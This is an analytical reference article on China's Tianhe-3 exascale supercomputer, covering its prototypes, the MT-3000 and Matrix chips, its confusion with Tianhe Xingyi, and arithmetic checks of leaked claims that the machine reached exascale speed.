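# Tianhe-3: the Tianjin prototype, the planned exascale supercomputer and what is known of its speed

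## What was announced in Tianjin, and which machines are called Tianhe-3

Tianhe-3 is a Chinese project to build an exascale supercomputer, one that can do at least 10^18 (a billion billion) calculations a second. The National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin began work on it in 2016 with the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), the military university that designs the Tianhe machines. Tianhe means "sky river", the Chinese name for the Milky Way. The centre showed a prototype in 2018 and promised the full machine for 2020. It has published no speed test of the full machine, and writers have since applied the name to several computers.

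The prototype went on public view on 17 May 2018 at the World Intelligence Congress in Tianjin. In *China unveils sample machine for new-generation exascale supercomputer* (2018), Xinhua described three sets of equipment, each about two metres high. In *Prototypes of Chinas Exascale Supercomputers Point to Some New Realities* (2018), on the website of the TOP500 supercomputer ranking, Michael Feldman counted six racks in Xinhua's pictures, one of them open and holding 20 server blades. He found no details of the processors or the speed in any of the reports. Xia Zijun, a deputy director at the centre, told Xinhua that the full Tianhe-3 should be ready in 2020, with 200 times the speed and 100 times the storage of Tianhe-1, the centre's first supercomputer.

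Two months later the Tianjin centre declared the prototype complete. A technology centre under the Ministry of Science and Technology had approved it in acceptance tests on 22 July, according to Xinhua's *China's prototype of exascale supercomputer passes tests* (2018), and the Tianjin centre's head, Liu Guangming, repeated the 2020 date. By January 2019 the Tianjin centre had run test work on the prototype for more than 30 organisations, including the Chinese Academy of Sciences, according to Xinhua's *China tests new-generation exascale supercomputer prototype* (2019).

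The 2020 target was set before the prototype existed. In January 2017 Zhang Ting, an engineer at the centre, promised a prototype by the end of that year and a complete system in 2020, according to insideHPC's *China to Develop Exascale Prototype in 2017* (2017). A month later Meng Xiangfei, the centre's director of applications, said the prototype would come in early 2018 and the full machine still in 2020. He also told China Daily, in *China to jump supercomputer barrier* (2017), that the machine would be Chinese "from processors to operating system" and located in Tianjin.

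No launch followed in 2020. In July 2022, China Daily's *Dedicated scientists help build supercomputer* (2022) still described Meng and his colleagues as "currently building the prototype" of Tianhe-3. That may be loose wording, or it may refer to a second prototype with a newer processor. In December 2023, the trade publication Data Center Dynamics reported that nobody had yet officially announced the full machine.

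### How supercomputer speed is stated

Engineers measure a supercomputer's speed in floating-point operations per second, or flops. These operations are additions and multiplications of numbers with a fractional part. A petaflops is 10^15 operations a second, and an exaflops is 10^18. The length of the numbers also matters, because most chips perform more operations a second on shorter ones. Scientific computing normally uses 64-bit numbers (FP64, or "double precision"), and so does the TOP500, which ranks supercomputers every June and November.

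A machine has two FP64 speeds, which can differ widely. The peak is calculated by multiplying the number of arithmetic units by the operations each can complete in a clock cycle and by the number of cycles per second. Real programs fall short of it because units sit idle while data arrive from memory or from other nodes, the individual computers that a network joins into one machine. Operators measure the LINPACK speed by running a program that solves *n* linear equations in *n* unknowns, which takes roughly (2/3)*n*³ operations, and dividing the number of operations by the running time. The TOP500 ranks machines by LINPACK speed. A machine's efficiency is its LINPACK speed divided by its peak.

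Tianhe-1A, the 2010 upgrade of Tianhe-1 that led the TOP500 list of November 2010, shows the gap between peak and sustained speed. Liu Guangming's Chinese newspaper feature *无限风光在险峰* (2017) gives it a peak of 4.70 petaflops and a sustained speed of 2.57 petaflops, which is its LINPACK result. It therefore sustained 55% of its peak speed. This efficiency varies widely among newer machines. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Jack Dongarra, 2026) puts the American El Capitan at 66% and the Japanese Fugaku at 81%.

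The centre's promise makes sense as a statement about peak performance, since 200 times Tianhe-1A's peak is 940 petaflops, close to an exaflops, while 200 times its LINPACK result is only 514. Depei Qian, chief scientist of China's national high-performance computing project, also defined the goal in terms of peak performance at a conference in November 2018. Feldman (2018), reporting the talk in *China Spills Details on Exascale Prototypes*, noted that most other countries were aiming for an exaflops on LINPACK. A machine with a peak of exactly one exaflops would meet the Chinese goal and, at Tianhe-1A's efficiency, score about 550 petaflops on LINPACK.

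Press reports often mix peak speed with LINPACK results. China Daily wrote in 2017 that Tianhe-3 would be at least ten times as fast as Sunway TaihuLight, then the world's fastest machine, and gave TaihuLight's peak as 125 petaflops. An exaflops is eight times that. The factor of ten is correct only if an exaflops is compared with TaihuLight's LINPACK result of 93 petaflops.

### The builders and the rival designs

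The Binhai New Area, a district of Tianjin, and NUDT founded the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin in May 2009, according to the centre's user training slides, *超算使用基础及技巧概述*. The division of labour has stayed much the same since then, with NUDT designing the hardware and the centre housing it and selling or granting time on it.

Phytium is the chip company most closely linked to the project. Its processors carry the Chinese brand name FeiTeng, a line first developed at NUDT, as was the Kylin operating system on Tianhe-1A. In 2016 Phytium presented a 64-core server processor with the instruction set of the British firm Arm, and Feldman guessed in 2018 that the prototype used some version of it. NUDT also had a pressing reason to design accelerators, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in many supercomputers, because in 2015 the US government stopped Intel from selling the ones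 NUDT had been using.

Tianhe-3 was one of three designs competing to become China's first exascale machine. The National Research Center of Parallel Computer Engineering and Technology led the Sunway design, which used its own ShenWei processors and was planned for Jinan. Sugon, a computer maker, used Intel-compatible processors under licence from the American company AMD and intended its machine for Shanghai and Shenzhen (Feldman, 2018, *China Reveals Third Exascale Prototype*). Each team installed a 512-node prototype, and Qian disclosed least about NUDT's. Feldman regarded all three as test beds and thought it would be hard to go from them to exascale in a single step. He considered the 2020 date less likely than it had seemed two years earlier.

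### Several machines, one name

Judging Tianhe-3's speed requires knowing which computer a figure describes. The 2018 prototype is the 512-node system displayed in Tianjin. Later research papers identified its chips as Phytium's FT-2000+ and an NUDT accelerator, the Matrix-2000+. In some Western accounts, the full machine is assumed to have the same two chips.

NUDT then built another prototype around a different processor, the MT-3000, also called Matrix-3000. The chip has 16 general-purpose cores and 1,536 accelerator cores, so it needs no separate accelerator. In 2022, NUDT described the chip and a test system with 1,024 nodes and a peak speed of nearly 12 petaflops. Timothy Prickett Morgan of the trade publication The Next Platform concluded from these papers that there had been two Tianhe-3 prototypes.

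The best evidence for a larger MT-3000 machine in Tianjin is a 2023 procurement notice, which The Next Platform published in translation. The buyer wanted 360,000 node-hours on MT-3000 processors to test software for calculating wind fields. The notice lists two host systems at the Tianjin centre, Tianhe-1A and a "Tianhe new generation system (including E-level verification system)". "E-level" is the Chinese shorthand for exascale. The buyer justified buying without competing bids by saying that only the Tianjin centre could offer computing on MT-3000 chips. The buyer therefore had an interest in calling the supplier unique, but no obvious reason to invent the system or its processor.

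More recent sources are consistent with the notice. The research paper *Bandwidth-Aware LLM Inference on Heterogeneous Many-Core Supercomputers* (2026) also describes the "Tianhe new-generation supercomputer" as an MT-3000 machine. *Tianhe Supercomputer Tops World Ranking Again* (2025), from the government of TEDA, the Tianjin development zone where the centre stands, reports that the centre was using the new-generation Tianhe for materials and weather research. That ranking is the Green Graph500, which compares how much work computers do per watt when they trace connections through large networks of data. It involves no FP64 test, so first place does not show whether the machine reached exascale.

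These sources do not use the name Tianhe-3. *Unfolding an Atomistic World* (2026), a paper on simulating reactor steel, reports running its program on "Tianhe-3", which it describes as having more than 110,000 nodes, each with one MT-3000 processor, and a total peak speed well above one exaflops. If the buyer in 2023 was right that only Tianjin had such processors, the new-generation system and the full Tianhe-3 are very probably the same machine.

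Two other computers can be confused with the planned exascale machine. The Tianjin centre's training slides, which date from 2021 or later, list a system called TH-3F with 5,000 nodes of 64-core Phytium chips. A machine of that size has a peak of a few petaflops, far below exascale. The slides list no exascale machine, though a beginners' course might well leave out a system with restricted access. A supercomputing centre in Changsha, NUDT's home city, opened a new Tianhe with a reported peak of 200 petaflops. Data Center Dynamics could not establish how it related to the rest of the series (*Changsha supercomputing center launches 200 petaflops Tianhe supercomputer*).

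### Is Tianhe Xingyi the same machine?

The most persistent confusion over the name Tianhe-3 concerns Tianhe Xingyi, which the National Supercomputing Center in Guangzhou, in southern China, unveiled on 6 December 2023. Xinhua's *China rolls out new-generation supercomputer* (2023) contained no figure for its speed. On the same day, Nicole Hemsoth Prickett of The Next Platform suggested that the machine used the MT-3000 processor, but called this an extrapolation that still needed confirmation.

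Early in 2024 Morgan wrote that the publication had been mistaken in placing Tianhe-3 in Tianjin. Morgan now placed it in Guangzhou and treated Xingyi as its nickname, "if we are understanding the codename correctly". The evidence was circumstantial. NUDT had installed Tianhe-3's predecessor, Tianhe-2, in Guangzhou, an exascale Tianhe was already rumoured, and Xingyi was a new Tianhe with no published specifications. Reports that Xingyi was only twice as fast as Tianhe-2, or about 200 petaflops, conflicted with this identification. Morgan attributed them to a translation problem, arguing that a 200-petaflops system "would not break any records".

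A reference page kept by the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood also treats Tianhe-3 and Xingyi as one exascale-class machine in Guangzhou. But Lockwood cites Morgan's article for the processor, so the page is not independent support for the claim that they are the same machine.

Some of the Chinese report's meaning was lost in translation. *国家超算广州中心发布新一代国产超算系统* (Ma, 2023) reported that general-purpose CPU computing, network, storage and application services had multiplied relative to Tianhe-2. The Chinese word *beizeng* can mean "double" or "increase several times over", and for computing it covered only the CPUs, whereas most of Tianhe-2's speed came from its accelerators. According to Asia Times, Chen Zhiguang, the Guangzhou centre's deputy director, put Xingyi's "general computing power" at about five times that of Tianhe-2A, the upgraded Tianhe-2. The same article described Tianhe-3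 as a separate machine in Tianjin.

Actual specifications appeared six months later, in an invitation to a training session in Hong Kong that the Guangzhou centre's Nansha branch co-hosted. The invitation, HKUST's *新壹代國產超算系統「天河星逸」宣講及培訓會* (2024), gives the FP64 peak of Xingyi's first phase as 30 petaflops. Xingyi's nodes do not resemble those of the MT-3000 machine either.

| | Tianhe-3 | Tianhe Xingyi, first phase |
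|---|---|---|
| General-purpose cores per node | 16 | 64 |
| Accelerator cores per node | 1,536 | none listed |
| Main memory per node | 128 GB | 512 GB |
| FP64 peak, whole machine | above 1 exaflops (claimed) | 30 petaflops |
| Source | *Unfolding an Atomistic World* | HKUST |

Xingyi's 30 petaflops is less than a third of Tianhe-2A's total peak of 100.7 petaflops, but between four and five times the peak of Tianhe-2's CPUs alone, which is close to Chen's "about five times". Tianhe-2 had 32,000 Intel Xeon processors, each with 12 cores at 2.2 GHz and eight FP64 operations per core per cycle. That comes to 211 gigaflops per processor, or about 6.8 petaflops in all. The official statements and the invitation therefore agree, and they describe a general-purpose machine with about a thirtieth of the speed that exascale requires.

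This is strong evidence that Xingyi and Tianhe-3 are separate machines. The evidence that they are the same machine is much weaker, because it is based on timing and a guess about the processor. The procurement notice also supports the view that they are separate, but the buyer wrote it before the Guangzhou centre unveiled Xingyi.

The 30 petaflops applies only to Xingyi's first phase. The Guangzhou centre completed a second phase in 2025 and now offers time on graphics processors (GPUs), according to HKUST's *新一代國產超算系統「天河星逸」二期升級宣講會* (2025), but that invitation gives no new speed, so the system's current peak is unknown. In Tianjin, it is unclear whether the "E-level verification system" was the 1,024-node prototype or something much larger, and when the full machine entered service. Neither NUDT nor the Tianjin centre has published a description of the finished machine under the name Tianhe-3,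 so linking that name to the new-generation Tianhe depends on users' papers and on inference.

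## Calculating what the prototypes could do

For a machine built from identical chips, the peak calculation takes two steps:

chip peak = cores × clock rate × operations per core per cycle

system peak = chip peak × number of chips

Cores are the separate computing units on a chip. If the clock rate is in gigahertz (GHz, billions of cycles a second), the chip's peak is in gigaflops (billions of operations a second). A thousand gigaflops make a teraflops. Anyone can therefore check an announced FP64 peak against the chips that are supposed to produce it. NUDT's totals for both Tianhe-3 prototypes match this calculation, but two press figures for their processors do not.

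### The FT-2000+ processor

Phytium's FT-2000+ has 64 cores. Each core handles two 64-bit numbers at once and can multiply and add in a single instruction, which counts as two operations, so it completes four FP64 operations per cycle. *Characterizing Scalability of Sparse Matrix-Vector Multiplications on Phytium FT-2000+ Many-cores* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2019) gives a clock rate of 2.3 GHz, which makes the peak 64 × 2.3 × 4 = 588.8 gigaflops. *Performance Evaluation of Memory-Centric ARMv8 Many-Core Architectures* (Fang, Liao and colleagues, 2021) gives 563.2 gigaflops for a chip run at 2.2 GHz. Programs that cannot combine multiplications with additions can reach at most half the peak.

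The figure most often quoted for the FT-2000+ is 614.4 gigaflops, which requires a clock rate of 2.4 GHz. The Next Platform gave it with a clock rate of 2.2 GHz in an article on AI tests of the prototype, and Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Exascale Supercomputer Prototype Tested with AI Workloads* repeated the mismatch. The 9% error hardly matters for the speed of Tianhe-3, because the FT-2000+ was never going to supply most of that speed. Even at 2.4 GHz, a peak of one exaflops would require about 1.6 million of these chips.

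### The Matrix accelerators and the 2018 prototype

NUDT's own accelerators began with the upgrade of Tianhe-2. NUDT had planned to use Knights Landing, the next generation of Intel's Xeon Phi accelerators, but the US ban prevented this. According to WikiChip's *Matrix-2000*, NUDT was already planning an accelerator and sped up the work after the ban. In the slides *Tianhe-3 and the exascale road in China*, Ruibo Wang of NUDT attributes the switch to a Chinese chip only to "some reasons".

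The Matrix-2000 chip has 128 cores at 1.2 GHz, each completing 16 FP64 operations per cycle, for a peak of 2.46 teraflops at about 240 watts. The upgraded machine, Tianhe-2A, had 17,792 nodes, each with two of these accelerators and two Intel Xeon processors, according to HPCwire (2017). The peak speeds of all these chips add up to 94.97 petaflops, the same figure WikiChip lists as the machine's peak.

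NUDT used a revised version, the Matrix-2000+, in the 2018 prototype. According to Wang, it has 128 cores running at 2 GHz, a peak of 2 teraflops and a power draw of about 130 watts. These figures imply eight operations per core per cycle, half as many as before, and a more exact peak of 2.048 teraflops. The newer chip was about a sixth slower than the old one at peak but used little more than half the power.

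Qian's talk in November 2018 gave the 512-node prototype a peak of 3.14 petaflops without naming the processor. *Brief Introduction of TianHe Exascale Prototype System* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2020) reports that each node has three Matrix-2000+ chips. At 2.048 teraflops per chip, the peak is 512 × 3 × 2.048 teraflops = 3.146 petaflops, which agrees with Qian's figure and with the 3.15 petaflops in NUDT's paper. These accelerators account for the whole total, so the official peak evidently leaves out the FT-2000+ chips.

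The FT-2000+ chips would have added very little to the prototype's speed. *Deploying and scaling distributed parallel deep neural networks on the Tianhe-3 prototype* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) lists 128 FT-2000+ nodes with 32 cores each. Together they equal 64 whole chips, or about 39 teraflops.

The list from Wei and colleagues also shows that "node" had two meanings on this machine. It has 512 Matrix-2000+ nodes, the same number as NUDT's, but each has only 32 cores, whereas each of NUDT's has three full chips with 384 cores in total. The memory sizes confirm that a user's node was a quarter of a chip. NUDT's total of 98.3 terabytes works out at 64 gigabytes per chip, and Wei and colleagues had 16 gigabytes per node. Either outside users could reach only a twelfth of the accelerators, or Wei and colleagues applied the official node count to the smaller unit.

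Feldman reports that Qian described the network as a "3D butterfly", in which data needed at most four hops to get from one node to another. Wang puts the prototype's network speed at 400 gigabits a second, but Wei and colleagues give 200.

Scaling this prototype up to an exaflops would have been impractical. The Next Platform, in its report of Wang's talk, calculated that the Matrix-2000+ accelerators alone would draw about 65 megawatts. The chip delivers about 15 gigaflops per watt, and China's 2016 exascale proposal called for more than 30.

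### What users measured on the 2018 prototype

Wei and colleagues at Xi'an Jiaotong University adapted PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks, to the prototype and trained four image-recognition networks. The simplest, LeNet, recognised handwritten digits. The other three, AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet18, sorted small colour pictures into ten categories. The team divided each batch of 128 images among several processes (running copies of the program), which exchanged results after each batch. They ran every test five times and averaged the results.

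On a single node, LeNet trained fastest with two processes, taking 4.0 minutes on the FT-2000+ and 4.6 on the Matrix-2000+. With 32 processes, the FT-2000+ node took 52 minutes. The Matrix-2000+ node took 37 minutes with 20 processes and ran out of memory with more. Wei and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the time processes spent communicating and competing for shared memory. Training AlexNet on four Matrix-2000+ nodes took 142 minutes with one communication library and 733 with another.

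The team then trained the three larger networks on up to 32 FT-2000+ nodes and 128 Matrix-2000+ nodes. Training time fell as it added nodes, which is modest evidence that the machine scales. The largest run used the equivalent of 32 accelerator chips, about 2% of the number in NUDT's description, and with one process per node, each process had only one image per batch to work on. The test is a poor guide to FP64 speed because training times do not convert into flops and PyTorch normally uses 32-bit numbers.

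An earlier test of basic matrix routines is closer to what LINPACK measures. *Performance Evaluation and Analysis of Prototype Tianhe-3 Cluster* (You et al., 2019) compared single nodes of the prototype with an Intel Xeon Phi 7210, from the Knights Landing generation that NUDT had wanted to buy. In multiplying dense matrices, the Intel chip was 6.8 times as fast as an FT-2000+ node and 14 times as fast as a Matrix-2000+ node. The comparison favors Intel because it uses a whole Xeon Phi but only half of an FT-2000+ and a quarter of a Matrix-2000+. If the Chinese chips scaled perfectly to all their cores, the Intel chip would be about 3.5 times as fast as either.

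The same test showed why the Matrix-2000+ fell so far short of its peak. A processor can reach its peak only if the program performs enough operations on each byte it fetches from memory. You and colleagues put the minimum at 3.1 operations per byte for the Intel chip, 5.2 for the FT-2000+ and 43.9 for the Matrix-2000+. Few scientific programs come near 43.9. The AI test that The Next Platform covered had a similar outcome. The FT-2000+ got close to its peak on large inputs, while low memory bandwidth (the rate at which data can move to and from memory) held the Matrix-2000+ back.

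### The MT-3000

In his slides, Wang announced a successor, the Matrix-3000, that might have eased this problem. It was to be a separate accelerator with more than 10 teraflops and HBM2, a fast memory stacked close to the processor. A new 64-core CPU was to add another 2 teraflops. Wang outlined a machine of 100 cabinets, each with 128 blades (removable circuit boards). The Next Platform put its peak at 1.29 exaflops, assuming that every blade would hold eight accelerators and eight CPUs, but its figures multiply to 1.23. The slides mention two kinds of blade, so each blade may have been meant to hold either eight accelerators or eight CPUs. In that case the maximum would have been about 1.02 exaflops.

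The chip that NUDT built differs from this plan in combining CPU and accelerator cores and in using ordinary DDR4 main memory. *Programming Bare-Metal Accelerators with Heterogeneous Threading Models* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the design from the programmer's side. Sixteen general-purpose cores run Linux at 2.0 GHz. The other cores run at 1.2 GHz and form four clusters, each with 24 control cores and 384 accelerator cores. Each control core directs 16 accelerator cores, which all carry out the same instruction at the same time. NUDT rates the chip at 11.6 teraflops in FP64 and 45.4 gigaflops per watt. At that efficiency, the chips for an exaflops would draw about 22 megawatts, a third of what the Matrix-2000+ would have needed.

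The clusters have no operating system, so programs must themselves move data between several levels of memory. The sizes below come from Fang and colleagues and from The Next Platform's account of NUDT's 2022 paper on the chip.

| Memory | Size | Shared by | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar memory | 64 KB | one control core | no figure |
| Array memory | 768 KB | 16 accelerator cores | 614 GB/s |
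| Global shared memory | 6 MB | one cluster | no figure |
| High-bandwidth shared memory | 48 MB | one cluster | 307 GB/s |
| Main memory | 32 GB | one cluster | about 30 GB/s in practice |

The array memory's 614 gigabytes a second is a calculated maximum, 512 bytes per cycle at 1.2 GHz. A chip's 96 array memories can together deliver about 59 terabytes a second. *Bandwidth-Aware LLM Inference on Heterogeneous Many-Core Supercomputers* reports that main memory supplies only about 120 gigabytes a second to the whole chip, which is some 500 times less than the array memories can deliver. The Next Platform gives a much higher figure, 204 gigabytes a second for each cluster, but this is more likely the theoretical maximum for all four clusters together, since eight channels of fast DDR4 memory provide that much.

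Main memory transfers 120 gigabytes a second, so a program must perform about 97 FP64 operations on every byte it fetches to reach the MT-3000's peak speed, more than twice the figure for the Matrix-2000+. When a program adds two long lists of numbers, each addition moves 24 bytes, because the chip reads two 8-byte numbers and writes one. Main memory therefore limits the chip to 5 billion additions a second, which is 0.04% of its peak.

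Matrix multiplication avoids the problem because it uses each number many times. Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes about 2*n*³ operations on only 2*n*² input numbers, so a program can load a block into on-chip memory and do many operations on it before loading the next. Fang and colleagues' best matrix multiplication program, which cut the matrices into blocks and kept them in on-chip memory, ran 392 times as fast as a straightforward parallel version on the same chip. LINPACK spends most of its time multiplying matrices, so a chip that would run many other programs slowly can still get a good LINPACK result.

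Startup time also slows short tasks. Starting work on all 24 control cores of a cluster took 700 microseconds with the basic software, and Fang and colleagues reduced this to 400. A cluster at peak speed could perform more than a billion operations in that time, so programmers have to give it large pieces of work.

### The MT-3000 prototype and its disputed peak

NUDT's second prototype has 1,024 nodes with one MT-3000 each, so its peak is 1,024 × 11.6 teraflops = 11.88 petaflops, nearly four times that of the 2018 prototype. The Next Platform, citing NUDT's paper, reports a LINPACK efficiency of 82.1%, which works out to about 9.75 petaflops. NUDT rounds the efficiency to 80% in the abstract.

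Morgan, writing for The Next Platform, argued that the abstract contains a mistake. In Morgan's reading, 11.6 teraflops is a single chip's LINPACK speed at 90.1% efficiency, so the chip's peak is 12.87 teraflops. Morgan cited another passage of the paper in support. But 1,024 such chips would have a peak of 13.2 petaflops, while the prototype's peak is "nearly 12" petaflops in the abstract and 11.88 in Morgan's own article.

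The chip's design also supports a peak of 11.6 teraflops. Fang and colleagues report that each accelerator core has three units that each multiply and add in one step, giving six operations per cycle. The accelerator cores therefore reach a total of 1,536 × 6 × 1.2 GHz = 11.06 teraflops. That leaves a plausible 0.54 teraflops for the control cores and the general-purpose cores. A peak of 12.87 teraflops would leave 1.81. Morgan estimates the general-purpose cores at 0.14 teraflops, so each control core would have to complete more than 14 operations per cycle, over twice as many as each accelerator core it directs. The peak is almost certainly 11.6 teraflops, and a single chip's LINPACK speed about 10.5. Using 12.87 instead would overstate the peak of 100,000 chips by 0.13 exaflops.

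Efficiency falls as a machine grows, because the nodes spend more time exchanging data. It dropped from 90.1% on one chip to 82.1% on 1,024, and NUDT projected about 75% for a system of 100 cabinets, according to The Next Platform. The system's speed depends on how many chips fit in a cabinet. Morgan assumes 256, which would give the 100-cabinet system a peak of 297 petaflops and a LINPACK speed of about 223 petaflops. Wang's earlier plan allowed for up to 1,024 accelerators per cabinet. At that density, the system would have a peak of 1.19 exaflops and, at the same 75% efficiency, a LINPACK speed of about 0.89 exaflops.

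## Checking the claims that the full machine reached exascale

An MT-3000 machine would need about 87,000 nodes to reach a peak of one exaflops. NUDT has published neither a node count nor a LINPACK result for the full Tianhe-3, so the reported speeds come from leaks, a conference talk and one research paper. The Next Platform (2021) published the earliest figure, and Data Center Dynamics' *More details slip out about China's two secret exascale supercomputers* (2021) reported higher ones a month later. The Next Platform's *Testing The Mettle Of The Top Supercomputing Iron On Earth* (2022) used the lower figure, but The Next Platform (2023) gave the highest so far. The newest figures are in *Unfolding an Atomistic World*, the paper on reactor steel, and Morgan's *A Deep Dive On China's "LineShine" All-CPU, Exaflops-Class Supercomputer* (2026).

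| Date | Peak (exaflops) | LINPACK (exaflops) | Origin | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | 1.3 | "functional exascale", no figure | unnamed person in the US | The Next Platform |
| November 2021 | 1.7 | 1.3 | David Kahaner, citing what he had been told | Data Center Dynamics |
| November 2022 | 1.3 | over 1 | the October 2021 report | The Next Platform |
| November 2023 | 2.05 | 1.57 | rumour, probably from a reader | The Next Platform |
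| April 2026 | 1.6 | none | users of the machine | *Unfolding an Atomistic World* |
| June 2026 | 1.7 in 2021, later 2.05 | 1.3 in 2021, later 1.57 | the earlier reports | Morgan |

### Where the figures came from

The October 2021 figure appeared in Nicole Hemsoth Prickett's article *China Has Already Reached Exascale – On Two Separate Systems*. Prickett's source, an anonymous person in the United States who knew about Chinese supercomputing, said that two Chinese machines had run LINPACK in March 2021. According to the article, OceanLight, the successor to Sunway TaihuLight, had a peak of 1.3 exaflops and a LINPACK result of 1.05 exaflops. Tianhe-3 had the same peak and "almost identical performance", but The Next Platform gave no number for its sustained speed.

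Three weeks later The Next Platform said it had first heard of the results in April, from a contact at a Chinese supercomputing facility who was unhappy that the engineers would get no international recognition. At least two people therefore gave similar accounts, one of them from inside China. It is unclear which of them supplied the figure for Tianhe-3's speed.

Kahaner, the founder of the Asian Technology Information Program, gave the higher figures in a talk at SC21, the main American supercomputing conference. He said he had heard only two days earlier that the first LINPACK run had reached 1.3 exaflops. Data Center Dynamics also reported that HPCwire had found several sources who confirmed the main points of his account. FOSSlife's *Fugaku Retains Official #1 Spot on TOP500*, which summarises HPCwire's report, calls the peak of 1.7 exaflops an estimate.

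The 1.3 figure was reported as a peak in October and as a LINPACK result in November. Data Center Dynamics explained the increase by saying that the earlier report described an incomplete system, which NUDT finished only at the end of October. That is possible, but if there had already been a LINPACK run in March, it is hard to reconcile with Kahaner's mention of a "first" run. Someone may instead have mislabeled the 1.3 figure when passing it on. Both accounts agree that Tianhe-3 had exceeded one exaflops on LINPACK.

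Both reports also identify the processor as the Matrix-2000+, the accelerator in the 2018 prototype, but that chip's power draw makes these speeds implausible. At a peak of 1.7 exaflops, those chips would draw about 108 megawatts, compared with 37 megawatts for the MT-3000. Prickett's source put OceanLight's power draw at 35 megawatts. If the speed is right, the reports almost certainly name the wrong chip.

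In 2026 Morgan tried to fit all the figures into one history. In this account, a "prototype" with Matrix-2000+ accelerators reached 1.3 exaflops on LINPACK in late 2021, and the full machine, with the newer Matrix chip, reached 1.57 exaflops by December 2023. But the two prototypes NUDT has described were each less than a hundredth as fast as the one in Morgan's account. The completion date is also doubtful, because the Guangzhou centre unveiled Tianhe Xingyi, which is probably a different computer, in December 2023.

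The figure of 2.05 exaflops has the weakest source. A reader commenting on Morgan's November 2023 article put the full Tianhe-3 at 2.05 exaflops. When Morgan asked for a source, the reader said that someone had mentioned the number verbally at the HPC China conference a month earlier and that there was "nothing official on it". Morgan then updated the article's table. The article now gives 2.05 exaflops "if the rumors are right", a figure that very probably came from this exchange.

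The reader gave no LINPACK result for Tianhe-3. The Next Platform printed 1.57 exaflops beside the new peak, but that number equals the peak multiplied by Kahaner's efficiency (2.05 × 1.3 / 1.7 = 1.57), so it is probably a calculation and not a second leak. Notebookcheck cites Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the TOP500, as saying that China has at least three unlisted exascale machines that deliver 1.3 to 1.7 exaflops. The ends of that range match Kahaner's two figures for Tianhe-3, so the report adds little independent support.

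Researchers have since published the size of OceanLight, which gives one way to check how accurate the leaks were. *Unfolding an Atomistic World*, by Haozhi Han and colleagues, lists the machine, under the name New Sunway, with 107,520 nodes and a peak of 1.5 exaflops. Both 2021 accounts had put the peak at 1.3 exaflops, so they were right that the machine was exascale but about 13% too low. The reader of 2023 described OceanLight as 105 cabinets of 1,024 processors, which also makes 107,520. Those details were already public, so the match shows that the reader followed the subject closely, but not that the remark about Tianhe-3 was correct.

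### What the node count allows

Han and colleagues, who work at Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Sun Yat-sen University, used Tianhe-3 themselves. They report that it has "more than 110,000 nodes", up to 11.5 teraflops per node and a peak of 1.6 exaflops. But 110,000 nodes at 11.5 teraflops each would give 1.27 exaflops, and a peak of 1.6 would take about 139,000 nodes. "More than 110,000" could mean 139,000, but it would be an odd way to describe that number.

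A faster chip could also explain the discrepancy. With 110,000 nodes, each would have to reach 14.5 teraflops, which the MT-3000 could do at about 1.5 GHz. But NUDT rates the chip at 1.2 GHz, and Han and colleagues' figure per node agrees with that rating. A simple error is another possible explanation. A table elsewhere in the paper gives 128,000 units of work for a run on 256 nodes with 50 units each, which should be 12,800.

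The table below shows what each node count would mean. The LINPACK column assumes an efficiency between the 75% that NUDT projected for a larger system and the prototype's 82%. **All these speeds are calculations, not measurements.**

| Nodes | Teraflops per node | Peak (exaflops) | LINPACK at 75–82% (exaflops) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110,000 | 11.5 | 1.27 | 0.95–1.04 |
| 139,000 | 11.5 | 1.60 | 1.20–1.31 |
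| 160,000 | 11.6 | 1.86 | 1.39–1.52 |

If Han and colleagues are right about either the nodes or the peak, Tianhe-3 is an exascale machine by peak speed, which is how the Chinese programme defined its goal. Whether it could also reach an exaflops on LINPACK depends on the node count. With 110,000 nodes it would need an efficiency of 79%, close to what the far smaller prototype achieved, but with 139,000 it would need only 63%. At the 75% efficiency NUDT projected, it would need about 116,000 nodes, and "more than 110,000" could be above or below that.

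The projected 75% efficiency may be too high for the full machine. NUDT projected it for a system of 100 cabinets. At 256 chips per cabinet, that system would have less than a quarter as many chips as Han and colleagues' machine, and efficiency tends to fall with size. Kahaner's figures imply 76% for the full machine, but they are part of the claim being checked.

The largest estimate, 160,000 chips, comes from Morgan's attempt in The Next Platform in February 2024 to work out how NUDT could have built the machine. Morgan started from the rumoured speeds and calculated how many MT-3000 chips would produce them, arriving at 625 cabinets of 256 chips, with a peak of 2.06 exaflops and a LINPACK result of 1.57 exaflops. Because the number of chips was chosen to match the rumour, the calculation shows that such a machine is possible but cannot confirm that Tianhe-3 reached those speeds.

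Morgan's total also relies on the doubtful chip peak of 12.87 teraflops. At 11.6 teraflops each, 160,000 chips have a peak of 1.86 exaflops. Reaching 2.05 exaflops would take about 177,000 chips, 60% more than the 110,000 in the only published node count. The number of racks is also uncertain, because Morgan describes the 1,024-node prototype as eight racks of 256 chips, which would hold 2,048. If each rack holds 128 chips instead, 160,000 chips would fill 1,250 racks.

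*Bandwidth-Aware LLM Inference on Heterogeneous Many-Core Supercomputers*, by Yao Lu and colleagues, hints at a lower speed. It gives the MT-3000's peak as 32.4 teraflops for 16-bit numbers (FP16). Each of the chip's arithmetic units should handle four such numbers in place of one 64-bit number, which would give about 44 teraflops at 1.2 GHz. The chips may run at about 0.9 GHz in daily use, which would explain the difference. Their FP64 peak would then be about 8 teraflops, and 110,000 nodes would fall short of an exaflops even at peak. This is weak evidence against a direct statement of 11.5 teraflops per node, and Lu and colleagues may have counted operations differently.

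### What researchers have run on it

Han and colleagues appear to have published the largest run explicitly attributed to Tianhe-3, using 8,192 nodes with a combined peak of 94 petaflops. The run shows that the machine is at least eight times the size of the MT-3000 prototype, but it used no more than 7% of the nodes that the paper describes.

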